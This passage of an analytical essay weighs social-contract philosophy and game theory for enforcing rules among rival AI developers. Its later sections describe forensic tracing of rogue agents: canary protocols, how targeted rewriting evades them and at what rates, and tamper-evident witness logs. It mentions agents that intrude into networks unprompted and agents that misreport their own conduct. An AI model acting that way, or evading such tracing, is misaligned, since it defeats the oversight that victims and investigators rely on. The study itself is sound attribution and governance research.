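3. They therefore lack a settled law that all accept, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and often the power to carry out a just sentence against someone who resists.
4. They have good reason to hand their power of punishment to a community that supplies all three.

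Locke's list covers agreed rules, adjudication and enforcement, but not fact-finding, because his complaint is about bias and he says little about ignorance. Uncertainty still strengthens his case, since bias can affect judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. Cable and colleagues found three similarities between the attempts on Library and Archives Canada and earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. A competitor of OpenAI might sincerely find these convincing, while OpenAI's staff might just as sincerely call them coincidence. An impartial judge with only the archived requests would not know the answer either, but would be no more likely to err in one direction than the other, and could admit that the evidence was insufficient. That would improve on two biased readings, though less than opening the developers' records would.

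Locke also argued that people are too negligent in other people's cases. If Birch's agent cancels a shipping firm's bookings, Birch's rival Alder gains little by paying to investigate or punish Birch. Self-help may protect the rivals from each other but leave outsiders with nobody to take up their case.

Locke sets a demanding standard for what counts as a common judge. He says in section 14 that independent governments are in a state of nature with one another even when they have made leagues. He adds in section 89 that political society exists only where people have handed their private power to punish over to the public. By this standard, a treaty that lets each member retaliate whenever it disagrees with a ruling does not create a common judge. The standard is too rigid to guide design, however, because rivals could give up part of that power, for example by promising not to retaliate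 until a tribunal has ruled.

Locke also saw that a common judge could be dangerous, because "absolute monarchs are but men" (section 13). A ruler with nobody above him is a judge in his own case, and his subjects must submit whether he acts from reason, mistake or passion. In the state of nature, someone who judges badly at least has to answer to other people. In section 93, Locke compares the defenders of absolute rule to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He therefore accepts only a government that rules by standing, published laws through impartial judges.

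Hobbes had already considered holding a ruler to conditions. He argued in chapter 18 that if the subjects said the ruler had broken them and the ruler denied it, there would be no judge left to decide, and they would have to fight. He called the worst that any government does to its people "scarce sensible" compared with the miseries of civil war. Whoever reviews the judge may indeed need reviewing too, but review is still useful because a second court can catch some of the first court's errors without being infallible. Locke's comparison is also a better test than Hobbes's, because the alternative to a common body is not always war, and a body with poor evidence and no one to correct it could easily do more harm than the quarrels it replaces.

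### Kant: honest parties who disagree

Hobbes and Locke both start from human failings. Kant's argument would hold among people who had none. It appears in sections 42 to 44 of the *Doctrine of Right*, which he published in 1797. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* summarises its starting point and its conclusion: everyone has an innate right to freedom, and a duty to enter a civil condition in order to secure it. The steps between are roughly these:

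1. Everyone has an equal right not to be subject to another person's will.
2. People who cannot avoid affecting each other will sometimes disagree about their rights.
3. Where there is no public judge, each may do what seems right to them, and nobody has to defer to anyone else's opinion.
4. Whoever enforces an opinion in these conditions subjects the others to a private will, however sincere and reasonable the opinion is.
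5. People who cannot avoid one another therefore have a duty to set up public laws, with a judge and the means to enforce them.

Kant states in section 44 that the need for public law does not come from any experience of human malice, because even good and law-abiding people would not be secure against one another's violence without it. Without public law, there is no judge whose verdict would bind both sides when their rights conflict, though Kant does not say that everyone in that condition acts unjustly.

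Kant was writing about disagreements over right, but his argument also applies to disagreements over fact. Suppose Alder's staff conclude from their network logs that Birch's agent attacked them, while Birch's staff conclude from their own records that it did not. Both teams have been honest and careful, but each has seen only part of the evidence. If Alder blocks Birch from its services, Birch loses access because of Alder's opinion. Greater honesty would not resolve the disagreement, but pooling the records might.

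Kant's judge has authority because it judges on behalf of all the parties, not because it knows more than they do, so it can still decide when the facts are uncertain. Uncertainty makes a judge more necessary, because it causes more honest disagreements, but it also limits what the judge may decide. Kant insists that a court must find a person punishable before it considers what good the punishment might do. A court that cannot tell who was responsible therefore may not choose someone to punish in order to deter others. It can still rule conclusively that nobody has proved the accusation.

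Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposes a federation of free states with no power to coerce its members. The argument for a common judge seems to lead further, to a world state, since states also judge their own disputes, but Kant gives several reasons for the weaker arrangement. One is that individuals may force each other into a state, but states already have a legal order inside their borders, so others may not force them into a larger one. Another is that a law of nations presupposes separate nations, which a single state would merge into one. He adds that states do not want a world republic, so the available substitute is a league that prevents war and gradually expands. He also feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

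According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant insisted on common institutions for states as a means to peace. In the *Doctrine of Right* he describes a permanent congress of states, which any member could leave, where they might settle disputes by something like a lawsuit. Scholars disagree about whether he thought states should stop there. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he saw the voluntary league as a step towards a federation with coercive powers, which states would have to join freely. Even without that further step, Kant gives a reason to set up a forum to hear disputes before anyone has agreed on how to enforce its decisions.

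### Hume and Bull: order without a sovereign

David Hume argued that people can cooperate without a ruler. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he gives the example of two men rowing a boat, who keep time with each other although neither has promised anything. He thought that rules about property arise in a similar way, as languages do, when people gradually notice that everyone gains if all follow a rule and that breaking it brings trouble. He thought a small society could live without government for a long time, until growing wealth made government necessary. He also thought that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project fails if he neglects his part. A thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest.

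This is encouraging for a handful of frontier developers, but each of Hume's rowers feels at once when the other stops pulling, while a developer can skip a precaution for months without any visible effect. Uncertainty about facts therefore weakens Hume's reply more than it weakens the arguments he opposed. Conventions may be enough where nobody gains by departing from them, as with a common format for logs, but they are much less likely to make a developer hand over a log that incriminates it.

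In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull argued that states form a society, despite having no government above them, because they recognise common interests and consider themselves bound by common rules. They keep order through diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers and sometimes war.

Bull could draw on Hobbes himself, who observes in chapter 13 that kings stand towards each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries. But because kings protect their subjects' industry, Hobbes says, this does not produce the misery that individuals would suffer in the same position. Bull added that states can bear life without a common ruler more easily because they are less vulnerable than individuals, who have to sleep and can die from a single blow, and because they differ much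 more in strength than individuals do.

This kind of order can survive much doubt about the facts because it does not need a verdict on every incident. Governments protest, deny, negotiate and often let a matter drop. That may be tolerable after 13 failed attack payloads, but it would be much less so after an attack that shut down hospitals, when the victim's government would be under pressure to blame somebody. Bull also recognised that order can conflict with justice. Two great powers might keep the peace by agreeing not to look closely at an incident, and the people it harmed would get nothing.

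### Nozick: acting on a guess is itself a risk

In chapters 4 and 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives uncertainty a more central place than any of these writers does. He starts from Locke's state of nature and supposes that people hire private agencies to protect their rights, and that one agency comes to dominate the territory. A few independents still want to catch and punish wrongdoers themselves. Nozick asks whether the agency can stop them without violating their rights.

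Nozick argues that people may be stopped from punishing others if their way of establishing guilt is unreliable. Punishment is permissible only if the person punished is guilty, and on Nozick's principle, someone who does not know that a person is guilty may not punish them, even if they are. Suppose that one developer, Alder, blocks the agents of a rival, Birch, after an intrusion because the attacker's username contained Birch's name. Alder has acted wrongly even if Birch was responsible, because on that evidence it could as easily have punished an innocent developer. Others may forbid such methods because of the risk they impose, but must compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage, for instance by protecting them. A body that stopped Alder from punishing Birch would therefore owe Alder some other protection against Birch's agents.

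The principle gives a direct reason to restrict self-help based on unverified attributions, but it restricts the common body just as much. If the body has only the same partial logs as Alder, it has no better right to punish Birch. Nozick also lets the accused resist a procedure when they have no information showing that it is fair and reliable, so a secret tribunal would fail his test even if it were accurate.

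Locke's complaint about rulers who judge their own case also applies to Nozick's own solution, in which the dominant agency decides for itself which procedures are reliable and prevails because nobody else is strong enough to impose a different view. Nozick's second chapter describes a more promising case, in which two equally strong agencies fight often and eventually agree to accept a third party's rulings whenever their own judgments differ. Evenly matched governments might accept a common judge in the same way, although Nozick's agencies do so only to escape repeated fighting.

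### How far the analogy fits AI developers

Two American developers are not in a state of nature, because their government can hear their lawsuits and enforce the results. They already have two of the three things that Locke says the state of nature lacks. They mainly lack a settled rule about what their agents may do and enough evidence to show who broke it. Congress could supply the rule, and a court order could produce much of the evidence. The philosophical arguments apply more closely to an American and a Chinese developer, because their governments have no common judge. But the parties are then states, and Hobbes thought that states could endure a state of nature.

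"Striking first" also means something different for an AI developer. A developer that would prefer to test a model for longer may release it early because it suspects that a rival will not wait. This follows Hobbes's reasoning about moderate people, since the developer acts out of fear and against its own preference. Much of that fear comes from not knowing what the rival is doing, so it would ease if inspectors could show that the rival was keeping the rule, even if they had no power to punish. Hobbes did not consider this remedy, and developers may find it easier to obtain than a sovereign.

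Having few developers helps because, as Hume argued, a few parties can watch each other and see what depends on their own conduct. But it also makes impartial judges hard to find within the industry. Hobbes excluded any arbitrator who stood to gain from one side's victory, and if Birch loses a case, Alder and Cedar may both pick up its customers. The judges would have to come from outside the industry, and so would many of the experts who advise them.

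Another difference is that the philosophers assumed somebody had chosen to break the rule, whereas an AI agent can break into a network without anyone at the company wanting it to. A judge then has to rule on the company's precautions, as one would under the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same kind of argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though about dangerous technology in general rather than rival AI developers. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing great harm or solve global coordination problems. He argues that if someone discovers a sufficiently destructive technology, civilisation might survive only with much stronger policing and global governance. His remedy includes extensive surveillance, which would give an enforcement authority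 the facts that Hobbes assumed his sovereign could find. That authority would also be closer than any court to the unchecked ruler that Locke warned against.

Differences in power are the analogy's biggest weakness. Hobbes's people accept a common ruler partly because any of them could kill any other. A leading developer, or the government behind it, has much less to fear from a small one and more to lose by submitting to a judge. That could change if weaker parties obtained capable AI agents of their own, since Hobbes thought even the weakest person could kill the strongest through stealth or alliances. Until then, his argument gives weaker parties more reason than stronger ones to want a common judge.

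## When rivals can enforce rules without a common body

A strong developer that will not accept a common enforcement body may still keep an agreement if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Its rivals can impose that loss themselves by ceasing to cooperate. The theory of repeated games shows when this threat is enough to prevent cheating, and how uncertain developers can be about each other's conduct while the threat remains effective.

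### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Alder and Birch agree to test each new model for three months before releasing it. In every period, each developer either complies or cheats. If both comply, each earns 3. If one cheats and the other complies, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cheat, each earns 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a single period, both cheat and each earns 1, although each could have earned 3 if both had complied.

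Repeated interaction helps rivals enforce rules because a developer that cheats can lose future cooperation. The developers' patience, d, is the weight they give to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period counts as 2.7 today. A developer has low patience if it is short of money or doubts that there will be a next period, for instance because it expects its next model to give it a lead its rival can't close.

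Suppose both developers comply until one cheats, after which both cheat for good. A developer that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of d, those losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today, so cheating brings no net gain if d is at least 0.5. The threat to cheat for good is credible because a developer that expects the other to cheat does best by cheating itself. The same reasoning makes mutual cheating stable from the first period, so the rivals still need a way to start cooperating.

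### When the alarm can be false

So far, each developer could see what the other did. Suppose instead that they see only a shared alarm, such as an intrusion that nobody can trace. The alarm goes off with probability q in a period when one of them cheats and with probability f when neither does. It doesn't identify a cheater, so any alarm ends cooperation for good.

It is easiest to count only what each developer earns above the 1 it would get from mutual cheating. Mutual compliance then adds 2 per period, cheating on a complier adds 4, and the periods after an alarm add nothing. Let W be the total value today of complying for as long as cooperation lasts:

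W = 2 + d(1 − f)W, so W = 2/(1 − d(1 − f)).

A developer that cheats once and then complies again gets 4 + d(1 − q)W. If cheating once does not pay, cheating for longer does not pay either, so compliance is stable when

2 + d(1 − f)W ≥ 4 + d(1 − q)W, or d(q − f)W ≥ 2.

The right-hand side is the immediate gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the extra risk of losing W. Substituting for W gives d(q − f) ≥ 1 − d(1 − f), which rearranges to

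d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

| Case | q | f | Least patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fairly good alarm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Poor alarm | 0.3 | 0.2 | None is enough |
| Poor alarm after a shared investigator improves it | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

False alarms count twice in this formula because they make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating and shorten the cooperation that a cheat stands to lose. Since d must be below 1, no level of patience is enough unless q is more than 2f. The poor alarm fails this test even though it sounds more often when somebody cheats than when nobody does. The multiple of f depends on the payoffs. If cheating on a complier yielded 4 instead of 5, q would have to exceed only 1.5f.

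The investigator in the last row cannot punish anyone. It only makes the alarm more reliable, and the rivals still enforce the rule themselves. With the more reliable alarm, fairly patient developers would keep an agreement that even the most patient developers could not sustain without it.

False alarms reduce the developers' payoffs even when both comply. The average payoff from compliance is 1 + 2(1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − f)). With d at 0.9, it is 3.00 if f is 0, 2.38 if f is 0.05 and 2.05 if f is 0.1. When f is 0.1, the first alarm comes after ten periods on average, and the developers lose nearly half of what cooperation could have added, though neither has cheated. Both know that the alarm was probably false, but if they ignored alarms, either could cheat without being punished.

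The model generously assumes that both developers receive the same alarm. If Alder retaliates over something in its own logs that Birch has never seen, Birch will think Alder has cheated. An investigator that announces its findings to both sides prevents this misunderstanding, even when the findings are uncertain.

### Shorter punishments

Permanent punishment is a poor response to an alarm that may be false. Suppose that after each alarm both developers cheat for T periods and then return to compliance. A cheat now risks losing only part of W, and compliance is stable if

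d(1 − dᵀ)(q − 2f) ≥ 1 − d.

For the fairly good alarm with d at 0.9, the shortest punishment that deters cheating lasts four periods. It raises the average payoff from 2.05 to 2.53, because a false alarm no longer ends cooperation permanently. But a milder threat only deters more patient developers, so the minimum patience needed rises from 0.71 to 0.82. Shortening the punishment doesn't help with the poor alarm, because q must still exceed 2f, and only better information can make an agreement work there.

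### Cartels, merchants and farmers

Economists first studied this problem to explain cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that have secretly agreed to keep output low. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. The firms keep to the agreement until the price falls below a certain level, then compete for a fixed time before cooperating again. The model therefore produces price wars even when no firm has cheated. By the same logic, a few months of retaliation between AI developers after an incident of unknown origin would not prove that anyone had broken the rules or that their agreement had failed.

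In a larger group, a merchant who cheats one partner can move on to another who has not heard about the cheating. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that judges who could not use force solved this problem for medieval traders. In their model, a merchant asks the judge about a new partner's record before trading. A merchant who has asked may bring a complaint if the partner cheats, and the judge may award damages. The loser can refuse to pay, but the judge records the unpaid award and later traders avoid the loser. The system works because asking, complaining and paying are each worth what they cost the merchants.

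This model is attractive for AI because a body could publish which developers had ignored its rulings, and cloud providers, insurers and customers could refuse to deal with them. But the model doesn't show how to find the facts, since it assumes that the judge decides correctly once somebody pays for a hearing. The history is also in doubt. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs that Milgrom and his co-authors used as their example. The blog Naked Capitalism (2015) mentions a public court dedicated to the fairs. The model's logic still holds, but the fairs can no longer serve as evidence that record-keeping judges managed without the state.

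Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) uses field evidence to compare communities that share pastures, forests or irrigation water. In those that lasted, the users did the monitoring themselves or hired guards who answered to them. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Monitoring often took little extra effort. Around Valencia, for example, a farmer waiting for his turn at the water could see whether the farmer before him was taking too long. AI developers cannot observe each other this way without inspections or shared records. Even Valencia's farmers had a water court as well as mutual monitoring.

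### Blame and deterrence when attackers can hide

Identifying an attacker does not oblige the victim to say so. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, analyse this choice as a "blame game". The attacker gains G from its attack. If the victim blames an attacker that is *vulnerable*, meaning that exposure or retaliation would hurt it, the attacker loses l and the victim gains g. If the attacker is not vulnerable, blaming it costs an unsure victim C, in reputation or in further retaliation. Keeping quiet costs the victim n, for instance because its public is angry. If v is the probability that the victim gives to the attacker being vulnerable, blame pays when

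v > (C − n)/(g + C).

The victim should be more than 50% confident before it blames anyone if g is 2, C is 4 and n is 1. If public anger raises n to 3, the victim needs to be only about 17% confident. A government under pressure after a serious incident may therefore accuse a rival with much less confidence, even though it has learned nothing new.

Tolerating an attack can be just as rational. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack. Edwards and colleagues explain that Syria had no good response, and that an accusation it could not back up would have made it look weak.

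Edwards and colleagues find that attribution alone does not always prevent attacks. An attacker that blame cannot hurt will attack even a fully informed victim. An attacker that blame can hurt will hold back from such a victim only if its loss from being blamed, l, is greater than its gain from attacking, G. The victim therefore gains more by reducing G or increasing l than by improving its own forensics. They also find that unequal knowledge is dangerous, because a party that cannot identify its attackers is a likely victim and may decide to strike first. Peace is more stable when both sides can attribute attacks, which is a reason to share the ability.

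Two peaceful rivals can also end up in conflict if a third party or an accident harms one of them, the victim blames the other, and the accused retaliates. AI agents that break into networks without instructions make such accidents more likely. The model does not cover a victim that knowingly blames an innocent party. Competing developers might be tempted to do this, which makes it riskier to rely on an accuser's word.

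*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and attack more often. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion onto a country already known for such attacks. A developer could likewise avoid suspicion when a competitor's agents have a bad reputation.

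Better detection can make this worse. Baliga and colleagues show how with an example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible:

1. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or be unmistakably Saudi.
2. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with a probability of 76%, so Iran retaliates. It also retaliates against Saudi Arabia when an attack is unmistakably Saudi.
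3. Iran then improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi.
4. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity.
5. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. Iran's confidence in them falls below 75%, it stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

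Iran's sensors now detect more attacks but deter none. Finding new attacks helps if the defender can identify the attackers about as well as before. Reducing false alarms always helps in this model, because each remaining alarm is stronger evidence.

A clue that proves guilt can also backfire. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If they later see an attack from North Korean servers that lacks this code, they may doubt North Korea was behind it and decide not to respond. In a numerical version of this case, the discovery raises the chance of an attack from one in four to one in three. Signed identities for AI agents could have the same effect if investigators began to treat unsigned agents as probably innocent.

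Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender deters more if it can commit to its responses in advance. Sometimes the best commitment is to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. A government facing an angry public will struggle to keep that commitment. A tribunal with published standards might find it easier, even if its members carried out the punishments themselves.

### What inspection gives away

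Rivals that lack information about each other's conduct could allow mutual inspections, but states seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a conflict between two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements, and there may be no such level when the same sites hold both the evidence of compliance and a state's other secrets.

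The starkest example Coe and Vaynman give is Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from coups that the United States was encouraging. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors for this reason, while the United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, so a party that is complying can look like a cheat if it has other secrets to protect.

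Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, because these took years to build and spies and newspapers could easily follow the work. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and inspections would have exposed weaknesses in each country's defences.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but it may be running a commercial product or a prohibited training run, and the records that would distinguish the two also contain trade secrets. Rivals might therefore be able to monitor a limit on the size of data centres without inspectors, but monitoring a limit on how developers train or test their models would require inside access.

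Negotiators can sometimes narrow what inspectors see. American officials first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept the same terms at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with more limited access, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also protect secrets by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust its impartiality and discretion. In their model, monitors can miss violations but never report false ones, so it probably overstates how reassuring inspection would be in a dispute over AI logs.

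### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The rivals in the worked game can only stop cooperating. States could also attack the project that alarms them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear powers during the Cold War. It is the main proposal for self-help between states, and its argument has four steps:

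1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let the state that controls it dominate every other. If that state lost control of it, all states would be in danger.
2. Rivals therefore have reason to stop any state that tries to get there alone.
3. They can do so fairly easily, by covertly degrading the project's training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres.
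4. A state that expects this response will not make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

Unlike the other threats in this section, sabotage can take away the gains from cheating. In the worked game, if the prospect of sabotage reduced the expected payoff from cheating on a complier from 5 to 3.5, compliance would become stable at a patience of 0.83, even with the poor alarm. Sabotage would also help against the attackers whom Edwards and colleagues found impossible to deter, because a state that is indifferent to blame may still want to avoid losing a data centre.

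Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on its own estimate of what a rival's project will soon be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A rival might reasonably doubt that a state would carry out a threat of preventive attack against a nuclear power today.

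Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals cannot reliably observe how close a project is to superintelligence. If they miss the signs, the threat fails, and if they misread ordinary research, they attack a state that was keeping the rules. The false-alarm rate matters far more here than in the worked game, because the innocent party may respond with force. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly concedes the difficulty, listing setting thresholds for escalation, watching rival projects and adapting verification as AI changes among the "wicked problems" that have no clear solution.

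*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answers critics mainly by arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. It says that states that feel threatened may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone approves, so it makes sense to agree on thresholds and reduce misunderstandings. This is a fair defence of managing the danger of sabotage, but it gives less support for relying on that danger. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is also especially sharp here, because the proposed transparency would help but would require states to show their data centres to the rivals threatening to destroy them.

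Covert sabotage is also hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues recount that Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic saboteurs while the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging their centrifuges. A developer whose training run keeps failing may likewise not know that it is being punished, and so have no reason to change its conduct, or it may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. And MAIM is no use against most of the incidents of 2026, such as an agent entering a statistics portal, because no government would bomb a data centre over them.

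### What better information can do, and what needs force

The poor alarm in the worked game shows most clearly why rivals need a shared source of information. No threat to end cooperation could have sustained the two rivals' agreement, but an investigator with no power over them made it workable. Both sides need the same information because unequal knowledge can tempt the weaker side to strike first, and rivals who see different evidence may each think the other began the quarrel. Baliga's results also suggest that a common enforcement body should first reduce false alarms and mistaken accusations, and should treat a rise in detected incidents as progress only if it can identify who caused them.

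Information stops helping when a party no longer fears its rivals. Even with perfect information, the worked game requires a patience of 0.5, and a developer that expects one more model to give it a lasting lead may be well below that. Edwards and colleagues find the same limit when the attacker is not vulnerable to blame. These findings favour a body that can do more than report, for example by having suppliers cut off a developer's computing power before the developer gains that lead. Such a body would still depend on the investigator, because the more force it can use, the more harm it does when it acts on a false alarm.

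## How to trace an incident to a developer

When a developer denies that an agent was its own, an investigator has to connect what the victim saw with what happened inside the developer's systems. The investigator preserves the victim's records, identifies the network addresses and accounts behind the intrusion, and looks for a matching session in the logs of a *model provider*, the company that hosts a model and records each call to it. The provider is usually the developer, but other companies also host models whose weights are public. The investigator then reconstructs what the agents did and tests other explanations.

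### From the victim's records to a suspect

An investigator first copies the victim's records, because the victim may destroy them while repairing the damage. These include the server logs, the files the agent left and the pages it read. The investigator computes a *hash* of each copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The investigator also notes exact times, which are needed later to search a provider's logs.

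The next step is to find out where the intrusion came from. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), lists the usual clues: text strings, timestamps, samples of malicious code, passwords, network addresses and the servers that controlled the attack. In the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, for example, the attackers carelessly used addresses linked to North Korean businesses. Many clues are weaker. The Stuxnet worm contained the word "myrtus", which some experts took for a biblical reference that pointed to Israel and others for an abbreviation of "my remote terminal units". An address often leads only to a rented server, so the investigator has to ask the cloud provider who paid for it.

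Several parties each hold part of the evidence about an incident, and each has some reason to keep its part private. Microsoft's proposal *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* notes that evidence about cyberattacks is also divided among several parties.

| Who holds the evidence | What they hold | Why they might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Server logs, altered files, the pages the agent read | Embarrassment, customers' privacy |
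| Cloud and telecom companies | Traffic records, the name of whoever rented a server | Duties of confidentiality; the developer may be a large customer |
| The model provider | The inputs, outputs, time and account for each session | Liability, trade secrets, customers' privacy |
| The operator, if it is a different company | The agent's instructions, tools and credentials | It may be to blame |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, informants' reports | Fear of exposing their sources and methods |

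A state that is a victim may have further reasons to stay silent. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) says states may worry that an accusation would reveal their own capabilities and weaknesses, or that their public would demand a response.

### Finding the session in the provider's logs

Outside traces may suggest a developer, but the provider still has to find one session among the many it was running at the time. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to do this. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, in something the agent will read. If the agent passes that text to its model, the canary enters the provider's logs next to the account that paid for the session. The protocol has four steps:

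1. The authorised party secretly draws k canaries from a larger list and writes them into a message, web page or file that the agent is likely to read.
2. It records when the agent read them, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions active in that window for any that contain at least m of the k canaries.
4. The provider ranks the matches. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the account details to the authorised party through a legal process.

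The first step, getting the agent to read a canary, is easy if the agent answers messages. Otherwise the authorised party has to guess where the agent will go next, and a canary that the agent never reads produces no evidence. The protocol therefore works best while the agent is still active. After an incident, an investigator could instead search for a long, unusual string that the agent read at the time, because Chocron and colleagues count any such string as a canary if it is unique within the window.

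The simplest canary is an invented reference code. In the tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had planted in conversations and server responses, as long as the operator did not filter what the agent read. An operator trying to hide can use software to reword all incoming text before the model receives it, which destroys the code. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use *semantic* canaries, which are combinations of properties such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech. The provider trains a classifier to recognise them. These properties survive rewording, and an operator who strips them out also risks removing information the agent needs.

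The researchers tested semantic canaries in chat conversations, on web pages and with an agent that solved hacking challenges. The table gives results for five planted properties. A match required at least three of them in conversations and four in the other settings. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the full list of possible properties, but not which five the authorised party had drawn, and rewrote any listed property it found.

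| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages that matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the search in conversations, where each property appears in few places. But with nine properties, the search still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations, and the rewriting had removed 28% of their names and 27% of their numbers. An operator could also discard every input that might contain enough canaries, but in the strictest tests this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages.

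Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, an error rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag about 150 of them in addition to the right one. A stricter setting that requires six matches out of nine lowers the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrongly flagged conversations, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. A second test with new canaries would narrow the list further, provided that the same innocent accounts did not tend to match both times. A match on semantic canaries therefore gives the provider accounts to examine, but the investigator needs other evidence before naming anyone.

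These were laboratory results, and no provider searched its live logs. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking test used only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Chocron and colleagues exclude two cases from their protocol. The first is a *self-hosted* model, which the operator runs on its own machines, so no provider has a log to search. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it might be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any jurisdiction, and a self-hosted model with public weights comes close to that. The second is a dishonest provider. If every provider reports that it found nothing, the investigator cannot tell whether the agent used a self-hosted model or a provider lied.

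It is reasonable to assume the provider is honest when the suspect is one of its customers. But many of the agents behind the incidents of 2026 were running in their developer's own training or evaluation. The provider and the operator are then the same company, which would have to search its own logs for evidence against itself. It also could not keep the request secret from the operator, as the protocol requires.

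### When the suspect wrote the records

Finding the right session only helps if its records are genuine. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that the evidence comes from the parties under suspicion. An agent may give a misleading account of its own conduct, and the company that runs the logging may omit, reorder or invent entries. The paper proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which outsiders could detect this.

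In the design, recording software called a *witness* records every model call, tool use, message to another agent, memory write and delegated task. An agent cannot do anything without taking at least one of these actions. The agents cannot control the witness, which keeps its signing keys in protected hardware. It numbers its entries and includes in each one a hash of the previous entry, so altering an entry causes a hash mismatch and deleting one leaves a gap in the numbering. The numbering is important because an ordinary tamper-evident log can show that the surviving entries are intact but may not reveal that others are missing.

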